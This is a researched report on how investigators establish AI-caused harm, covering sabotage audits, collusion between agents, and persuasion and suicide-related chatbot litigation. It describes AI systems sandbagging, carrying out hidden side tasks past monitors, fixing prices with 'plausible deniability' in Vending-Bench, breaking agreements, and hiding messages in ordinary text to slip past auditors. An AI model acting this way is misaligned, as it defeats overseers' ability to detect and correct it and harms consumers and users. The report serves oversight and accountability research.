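People have disguised sabotage as equipment failure before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed. Engineers at first attributed the damage to equipment failure, which was reasonable because these centrifuges often broke anyway.

The journalist Kim Zetter reported that Iran had about 8,700 centrifuges installed and normally replaced up to 10% of them a year, or a little over 200 in three months. Later estimates suggested that it had replaced between 1,000 and 2,000 over a few months, several times the normal rate. International inspectors noticed the increase, but they could not tell from the rate whether the cause was sabotage or a bad batch of parts.

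The worm's code showed that it was sabotage rather than an error. A security company in Belarus found the worm while investigating a computer in Iran that kept restarting. Researchers elsewhere then worked out that it contained instructions for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, which nobody would write by accident. It was harder to establish who was behind the worm. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

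If a model committed sabotage, investigators might never find the equivalent of Stuxnet's code. They would have the flawed script, but it would look like an ordinary mistake. Any intention behind it would be in the model's weights, which nobody can yet read the way researchers read that code.

### Audits for planted flaws

Investigators can instead examine the model itself for a disposition to sabotage. To test whether its auditing methods would find one, Anthropic gave some models bad behaviour on purpose and had auditors look for it. Anthropic describes these results:

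| Models | What the researchers planted | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 model | Subtle misalignment, with extensive training to make it hard to discover | Human investigators found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ten different system prompts | A different odd behaviour in each | An automated audit found seven of the ten |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 variants | Subtle misalignment, through realistic training | The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than the normal versions |
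| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants, mixed with two harmless models | A disposition to sabotage Anthropic, with no training to conceal it | A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and wrongly flagged neither harmless model |

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Catching seven out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%, and an audit that caught only 40% of saboteurs would still have about a 6% chance of catching all three. One of the three behaviours the automated audit missed was a passive form of research sandbagging, which looked much like ordinary weakness. Extensive effort went into hiding the planted trait only in the Haiku exercise, and that model was much less capable than Opus 4.6.

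In the Sonnet 4 exercise, a short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four variants. It also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in the four normal versions. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to how it had trained the normal versions for the study. An auditor who did not know which models were which might have investigated all eight.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out sabotage when told to. The model had to complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its main job, and it succeeded 18% of the time when monitors could read its reasoning. The 82% failure rate includes any attempts in which the model did the side task badly, so it doesn't measure how often monitors caught it. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught, although it does not consider the test strong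 evidence. The conclusion is more convincing for diffuse sandbagging, which would take many attempts, than for a single act of targeted sabotage.

No audit can be complete. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no practical amount of testing will find. Even if an audit did find a disposition to sabotage, every fault in the model's past work would become more suspicious, but the audit would not show which faults were deliberate.

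### What a lack of incidents shows

Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage depends partly on nobody having seen them try. Its first report making this case (Anthropic, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release, so that the analysis could also apply to later models. The report put the risk at "very low but not negligible".

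METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic's tests could in theory miss a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning by Opus 4, meaning reasoning too simple to need writing down. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. It also recommended that Anthropic track incidents.

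In February 2026, Anthropic gave more weight to past experience, arguing that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for important work, that consistent misaligned goals would probably have produced warning signs by then. The main exception it described was a model that had to avoid being caught. Such a model might do nothing for months, or act only in ways nobody would notice, so a clean record would not be enough to show that it was aligned. Anthropic considered this very unlikely in current models because it would expect to see less careful failures first.

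METR again agreed with the overall estimate, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

How much a quiet period should reassure anyone depends on what they would have seen if the model were misaligned. Suppose an investigator starts with a 5% probability that a model is disposed to sabotage:

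- If it would act openly, and someone would notice within a few weeks 80% of the time, a few weeks without an incident lower the probability to about 1%.
- If it would degrade its work, and someone would notice only 5% of the time, the same weeks lower the probability only to about 4.8%.

Anthropic rates monitoring as only a weak protection against diffuse sandbagging and relies mainly on the model being unlikely to want to do it. Its evidence for that includes a lack of incidents, which is a weakness in its case because a lack of incidents is least informative about damage that monitoring would miss. The company has other evidence, including its alignment tests and the fact that people still take part in all critical research. It expects that sandbagging could at most roughly quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

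The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its automatic monitors did not cover all internal use or any external use, and that it had made only a modest effort to check whether staff reliably reported bad behaviour. It also did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later described. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but neither organisation had taken into account a serious incident involving the model they were assessing. Anyone who read the transcript could see that break-in, but a reader could miss a subtly flawed analysis.

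In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, all of which were open acts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues from experience with earlier models that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but it acknowledges that models might be better at covert action than the company believes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's October response as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

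## Collusion between AI systems

Companies often use one model to check another's work, and the check fails if the two models cooperate against the people who deployed them. How much evidence this leaves depends mainly on how the models coordinate.

| How the agents coordinate | What a complete record contains | What an investigator still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Open messages | The plan, in words | That the agents knew they were breaking a rule |
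| Messages hidden in ordinary text | The text, but not its second meaning | That there was a message at all |
| No messages | Each agent's actions, and perhaps its reasoning | That the agents were responding to one another, not to the same conditions |

### Agreements in plain words

The clearest recorded case of open coordination is the message board that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face intrusion. Smaller cases have occurred in simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. Each agent is told, in a prompt Anthropic quotes, that only the most profitable will keep operating and that the others will be shut down.

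Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs in which Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

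An investigator with this transcript could easily show that the model knew the rule. It is harder to tell how the model would treat real customers, because it also wrote that its customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Anthropic now cites the episode as a milder form of the biased reasoning it found in the PyPI incident.

Fable 5's rate of collusion per email to other agents was more than double that of Opus 4.8. It also sent about six times as many of these emails, which gave it more chances to collude. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

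In a later run with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the models' messages revealed much more than their prices. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models emailed one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Competitors on one street normally charge nearly the same amount, so the prices alone would not look suspicious, but the emails show that the models had an agreement and that Sol broke it.

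### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Two models could also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, such as a summary or a code comment. A log would preserve every word, but a reader could still miss the message. *HANSARD*, the record-keeping design for groups of agents, lists such covert channels among the ways agents might defeat an investigation. It acknowledges that a hidden encoding leaves no gap in the log for an auditor to notice.

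Investigators can look for the effects of collusion instead. One sign is an agent that acts on information it had no legitimate way to get. Investigators can also have a separate model paraphrase every message before delivering it, which should destroy most hidden signals, and see whether the agents behave differently.

Suppose a reviewing model approves 30% of another model's faulty patches, but only 10% once the accompanying comments have been paraphrased. The original wording affected the reviews, but the cause may have been a confident tone rather than a secret message. If paraphrasing made no difference, that would not show that the reviewer's judgment was independent, because two copies of one model may miss the same faults due to shared blind spots, which paraphrasing would not remove.

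### How prices can rise without an agreement

The best evidence of coordination without messages comes from pricing software. Economists often study it in a simple simulated market with two sellers, in which each unit costs 1 to supply. The standard version has a competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, the demand formula gives roughly these profits per period:

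| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If both prices start at 1.92, the first seller can earn 7 more by undercutting for one period. But if the second seller responds by cutting its own price, and both charge 1.47 in the next period, the first seller earns 12 less in that period. It then makes about 63 over the two periods, instead of the 68 it would have made by not undercutting.

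Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn this by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge, given the prices in the previous period. After each period it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period)

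Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much it values future profit. Two such programs can arrive at high prices as follows:

1. Both start with arbitrary estimates and occasionally try a price at random.
2. When prices happen to be high, one program tries undercutting. Its profit rises that period, which makes undercutting look good.
3. The other program loses customers. By trial and error, it learns that cutting its own price is the best response to being undercut.
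4. Undercutting now leads to a spell of low prices. Because the formula includes the value of the next period, the first program's estimate for undercutting falls below its estimate for leaving the price alone.
5. Both programs keep their prices high.

Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the earlier prices. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this behavior, so some economists doubted that it would occur in real markets.

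The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar programs restricted their output, which also raises prices. Programs without memory restricted output even more than programs with memory. A program can't punish a rival's actions if it can't remember them, so the programs without memory had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

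### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents sold in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices rose well above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 update.

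A small change in the prompt made a large difference to prices, though a shopkeeper could reasonably write either version. When the prompt included an instruction not to "undermine profitability", prices sometimes went above even the monopoly level. Prices were substantially lower, though still above the competitive level, when it instead included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

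Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in two ways. First, they measured how each agent responded to its rival. After a rival cut its price by $1, an agent cut its own by about 10 cents on average with the prompt that led to higher prices, and by about 2 cents with the other prompt. Second, they went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount.

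This is good evidence that fear of a price war helps keep prices up. But the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Other things must explain most of the gap between these prices and competitive ones.

Without communicating, language models can divide markets as well as raise prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different products. It also cites work on shopping platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platforms and sellers were not competitors, so an investigator looking for matching prices would miss this behaviour.

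### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, they used whether each brand's headquarters had decided to adopt the software to predict which stations would adopt it.

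In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but did not raise them at stations without local competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. Better demand forecasting should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern points to weaker competition.

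Price data from the German petrol stations do not show how competition weakened. The stations' software may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's programs did. But Harrington (2024) notes that many of the stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems, and its design could have weakened competition without any learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses collusion among firms that adopt the same software. Telling these explanations apart would require access to the software.

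### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Regulators infer collusion from prices much as the petrol study did. They look for margins that rise without a change in costs or demand, and for rivals that quickly match every price cut, then compare the market with similar ones elsewhere. This can identify markets worth investigating, but it rarely proves an offence. American law prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and EU law covers agreements and concerted practices. A business that watches a competitor's prices and independently decides not to start a price war has usually broken neither law.

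The emails in Vending-Bench would be strong evidence of an agreement if real companies' agents had sent them. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues made no agreement that anyone could produce in court. A note such as "avoid a price war" wouldn't help a prosecutor much, since a seller who wasn't colluding might write the same thing.

The companies' own intentions may be no easier to use as evidence. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that a business may not know what strategy its software has learned. A careful merchant might ask the model, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. In 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told a conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so American officials are unlikely to accept ignorance as an excuse.

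### When no single agent was necessary

An investigator who can prove that agents acted together may still struggle to say which of them caused the harm. Suppose a company releases a payment when at least two of three checking agents approve it, and all three approve a fraudulent one. If agent A alone had refused, the approvals from B and C would still have released the money. The same is true of B and C, so no single agent is a but-for cause of the loss, even though the company would not have released the payment without their approvals.

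The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other agents whose actions would have to change before this agent's action became decisive. For agent A the calculation is:

1. As things happened, A's approval was not decisive, so *k* is more than 0.
2. Change B's approval to a refusal. Only A and C now approve, and the payment needs both of them.
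3. One change was enough, so *k* = 1 and A's responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

B and C also get one half each. The total is 1.5, so these figures are not shares of the blame. They shrink quickly as a group grows. If 700 agents join an attack that any 50 of them could have carried out, *k* is 650 and each agent's responsibility is 1/651. An agent that organised the attack would get the same figure as one that followed orders, if the others could have replaced either.

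Someone could exploit this on purpose by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents. *HANSARD* calls this "attribution laundering" and proposes to detect it by replaying the incident from a tamper-evident log. The replays remove one agent at a time and then all of them together, and measure how much each removal lowers the probability of the harm. The results go into a figure called the synergy residual:

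ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all the agents

A value near 1 means the group caused the harm although no single member was necessary. The architecture also divides responsibility among the agents by their Shapley values, a game theory method that averages the difference each agent's removal makes across every possible order of removal. The table compares the payment example with a stricter system that requires all three approvals.

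| Measure | Any two approvals are enough | All three approvals are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one agent | 0 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility, each | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Synergy residual ρ | 1 | −2 |

*HANSARD* does not use Chockler and Halpern's measure itself, because it relies on a newer definition of causation that lets a replay hold other agents' actions fixed only as they really happened. This definition works well when a backup agent was available but did not act. Suppose A and B approved the payment, and C would have stepped in only if one of them refused. A replay can keep C inactive and remove A, and the payment then fails, which identifies A as a cause. If all three agents approved, the payment still goes through when a replay removes A and holds B and C to what they did. The same is true of removing B or C, so no agent counts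 as a cause on its own, and only the residual shows that the group caused the approval.

### How much proof each claim needs

*HANSARD* reports causes, responsibility and accountability separately. Accountability passes from the agents to the people or companies they acted for, depending on what those people could have foreseen and prevented. The strength of the evidence limits what an investigator may claim:

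- An account pieced together from the agents' records, without protected logging, is good only for forming hypotheses.
- A sealed record from one independent logging system, with proof that nothing is missing from the channels it covers, supports a description of what happened.
- The same record with successful replays supports a claim about what caused the harm.
- Matching records from separate organisations, in addition to the replays, support naming the person or company responsible.

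The operator has to install the logging before an incident. These limits seem too strict in some cases. OpenAI had no such system in July 2026, so every finding about the Hugging Face intrusion would count as a hypothesis, even though matching evidence from two companies leaves little doubt that OpenAI's agents did it. The limits make more sense for claims that one particular agent or customer was to blame.

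Nobody has yet tested the design on a real or simulated incident. Its creators describe it as an architecture, not a working system, and say the residual still needs calibrating against cases with known causes. False alarms are a likely problem because engineers often run spare agents for reliability, which looks the same as laundering. A study the creators cite also found that no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

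### Finding the step that went wrong

When agents make mistakes but hide nothing, an investigator might ask another model to find which agent was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared three ways of doing this. The model could read the whole log at once, check it one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contained the error. The halving method needs only seven questions for a 128-step log, but an early wrong answer sends the search to the wrong part of the log.

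The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Those results come from models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models very probably do better, but they still make mistakes on large cases, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the Hugging Face transcripts.

The benchmark also assumes that each failure has one decisive error, the earliest one that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed. The fraudulent payment has no such error, because correcting any one of the three approvals would not have stopped the payment.

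## Subtle persuasion and the difference between one conversation and a population

When a chatbot changes someone's mind, the provider's log usually contains every word the chatbot wrote. But the change happens in the reader, who may not know what caused it, and the same words might not persuade someone else. Researchers can measure the average effect on a large group much more reliably than the effect on any one person in it.

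### How a trial measures persuasion

The largest set of experiments so far involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this procedure:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns some participants to a chatbot with instructions to argue for a particular stance. The others form a control group, which has no persuasive conversation.
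3. Participants talk to the chatbot for two to ten turns. The average was seven turns and nine minutes.
4. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings.

Because participants are assigned to the two groups at random, news, advertising and second thoughts affect both groups about equally, so a large difference between the averages must come from the conversations. But that difference doesn't explain any one participant's answer, because someone who moved from 40 to 60 might have moved without the chatbot.

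The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.76 points on average. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

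Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a companion study in which short chats moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale.

Newer models can be more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over debaters who had received coaching disappeared, which suggests that it won mainly by supplying more claims.

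### How long the effects last

Much of the persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An investigator arriving that late would be looking for a much smaller change than the conversation first produced.

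*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller experiment with about 50 people, suggests that some effects last two weeks, but it is weak evidence that they grow. Its index of persuasion rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index also rose after a neutral conversation, so the gap between the two conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

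People whose survey answers change may not act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found that those that changed attitudes most were not the best at persuading people to act, for example by signing a petition.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

These trials paid people to discuss a chosen issue, which ordinary users might never raise. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the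 subject naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

| Average shift toward the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

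The stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade its users. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to prompt more talk about the economy.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that stealth persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Fading probably explains some of the remaining difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among users who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimate was 0.14, but that comparison is less reliable because the users' own behaviour determined who was in it.

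These results are reassuring about a company that quietly edits its chatbot's instructions, but less informative about one that trains a model to persuade, or one that slants its chatbot's answers on many subjects for years. The researchers could detect the small effect only because they had created a control group in advance.

### Whether users notice

Users of the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, with an average rating 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale. That difference is large enough to detect by comparing groups, but a complaint from one user would prove little. These users knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice less.

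Influence may be harder to notice when the AI is helping someone write. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. These participants argued that side more often in their posts, and their answers to a later survey also shifted toward it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments on other social issues with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the effect. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than similar text that people only read. A transcript of such a session is hard to interpret because the finished text mixes the assistant's words with the user's, and the user has accepted all of it.

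The best-known test of whether outsiders notice took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, without its users' knowledge. People there post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum from accounts with invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025.

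The researchers reported in their draft paper that no user had raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts, so the company could see signs of automation that readers missed. But nobody had warned the readers, and people do not usually check who wrote a comment, so the experiment doesn't show that a suspicious reader would have missed the AI's involvement. Software that detects machine-written text would at best have established that an AI was involved, not what it was trying to do.

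The deltas are rare evidence because each is a dated statement, from a named account, that a particular comment changed the user's mind. According to the draft, the AI accounts earned them three to six times as often as human commenters. But the researchers had not randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters, and someone who gave a delta to an AI might have given it to the next person who made the same argument. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent.

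People are also poor judges of whether a persuasive AI is telling them the truth. In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied. Knowing the chatbot's purpose seems to help, but a provider can only disclose a purpose it knows about. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect.

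### Twenty thousand changed minds

Suppose a chatbot with a million users raises support for a policy among them by two percentage points, from 50% to 52%. It has added a net 20,000 supporters, enough to decide a close election. (A two-point rise in average agreement on a 100-point scale would be different, since everyone could move slightly without anyone changing sides.)

Nobody could identify the 20,000 people the chatbot persuaded. If it turned nobody against the policy, 500,000 of the 520,000 current supporters would have supported the policy anyway, so a supporter chosen at random has about a 4% chance of having been persuaded by the chatbot. Interviewing the supporters would not help much, because people persuaded by a chatbot can give the same reasons as everyone else.

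Even the total effect on a population is hard to establish. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a trial would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 52%, and about 39,000 to detect a rise to 51%. Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces the number of people needed but doesn't remove the problem. In the stealth experiment, 2,566 people completed the final survey, and the one-point shift in the hypothetical vote had a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among a million users, that interval would range from 16,000 votes lost to 37,000 gained.

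### The probability that exposure caused one person's harm

Courts have to decide about individuals, and in toxic substance cases they sometimes use studies of groups. The main figure is the relative risk (RR), the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people.

Imagine that 120 in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users develop a delusion in a year, compared with 100 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk is 1.2. Of the 120 cases, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that chatbot use caused any one of them is 20/120, or about 17%. The general formula is:

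probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A relative risk of 2 gives a 50% probability of causation, and a relative risk of 3 gives 67%. Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not, so some American judges have looked for a relative risk above 2.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and each could fail for chatbots:

- The two groups are alike apart from the exposure. Lonely or unwell people may use chatbots more, which would raise the relative risk even if chatbots were harmless.
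- The person is typical of the group. If the relative risk is 3 among people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, the figure for one of them is 67%, whatever the average is.
- The exposure does not bring forward harm that would have happened later in the same period. If that were all it did, the relative risk would be 1 even though the exposure had affected every case.
- The exposure never prevents the harm. Suppose chatbots prevented 30 of the 100 background cases and caused 50 new ones. The total would still be 120, but the probability of causation would be 50/120, or about 42%.

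If the comparison is fair and there is no acceleration, the formula gives the lowest possible value for the average case. For a rare harm with a relative risk of 1.2, group data alone are consistent with any figure from 17% to 100%. The upper extreme is implausible and would mean that chatbots prevented all 100 cases that would have occurred without them and caused all 120 that did occur. Narrowing the range requires evidence about the person, such as a chat log.

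The same arithmetic applies to opinions. In the 2026 trials, 48% of people who had opposed a statement supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different kinds of human persuader. If the AI would also have converted everyone a human could, the chance that one of the AI's converts would have resisted the human is between 29% and 50%. So even when an AI is unusually persuasive, it may not be more likely than not that a particular convert would have resisted a human making the same case.

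### Chat logs in lawsuits over suicides

Evidence about an individual case is much stronger in lawsuits over conversations that preceded a suicide. These cases have an identified person, an account, a long record of messages about the harm itself, and a date. The two sides dispute whether the conversations caused the death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

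OpenAI replied that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him.

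Both sides rely on the same log, and both sets of counts may be accurate, but neither shows whether he would have died without ChatGPT. An early history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have, but the chatbot could still have made the difference, since a vulnerable person may be easier to harm. The order of the messages is probably more useful than the totals. It would be better evidence of influence if his plans became firmer soon after particular replies, or if he dropped a plan to tell someone after the chatbot discouraged it.

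A log of suicidal conversations followed by a death is also weaker evidence that the chatbot contributed than it first appears. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many people at risk, some would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote.

In the earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death in February 2024 of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. The complaint quotes a character urging him, in their last exchange, to "come home". His mother reads this as encouragement to die, while an engineer might read it as romantic role-play from a model that had failed to detect what he meant. The log records the words and when they were sent, but not how Sewell understood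 them.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company was bankrupt. *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) announced that a coalition of states had filed a notice in the bankruptcy raising concerns about safety and privacy.

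Raine's case is still going. In February 2026 a California court coordinated it with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last years. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful-death claims in cases like these will probably depend on causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of responsibility, though there are exceptions.

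Eight American states took a different approach in October 2026. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite the sycophancy of OpenAI's models, or their habit of flattering and agreeing with users, as evidence that the company manipulates people. A state that sues over misleading claims can often win without proving that the product caused a particular person's death.

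### A version change as a natural experiment

Nobody could ethically run a trial that exposed suicidal people to a worse chatbot. But providers often change their models for everyone at once. This can create a natural experiment, a comparison in which no researcher assigns people to groups.

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Anyone who had saved conversations from before, during and after could compare the replies. A researcher with access to both versions could also send each the same prompts. This would show how the model's behaviour changed, but not what happened to its users.

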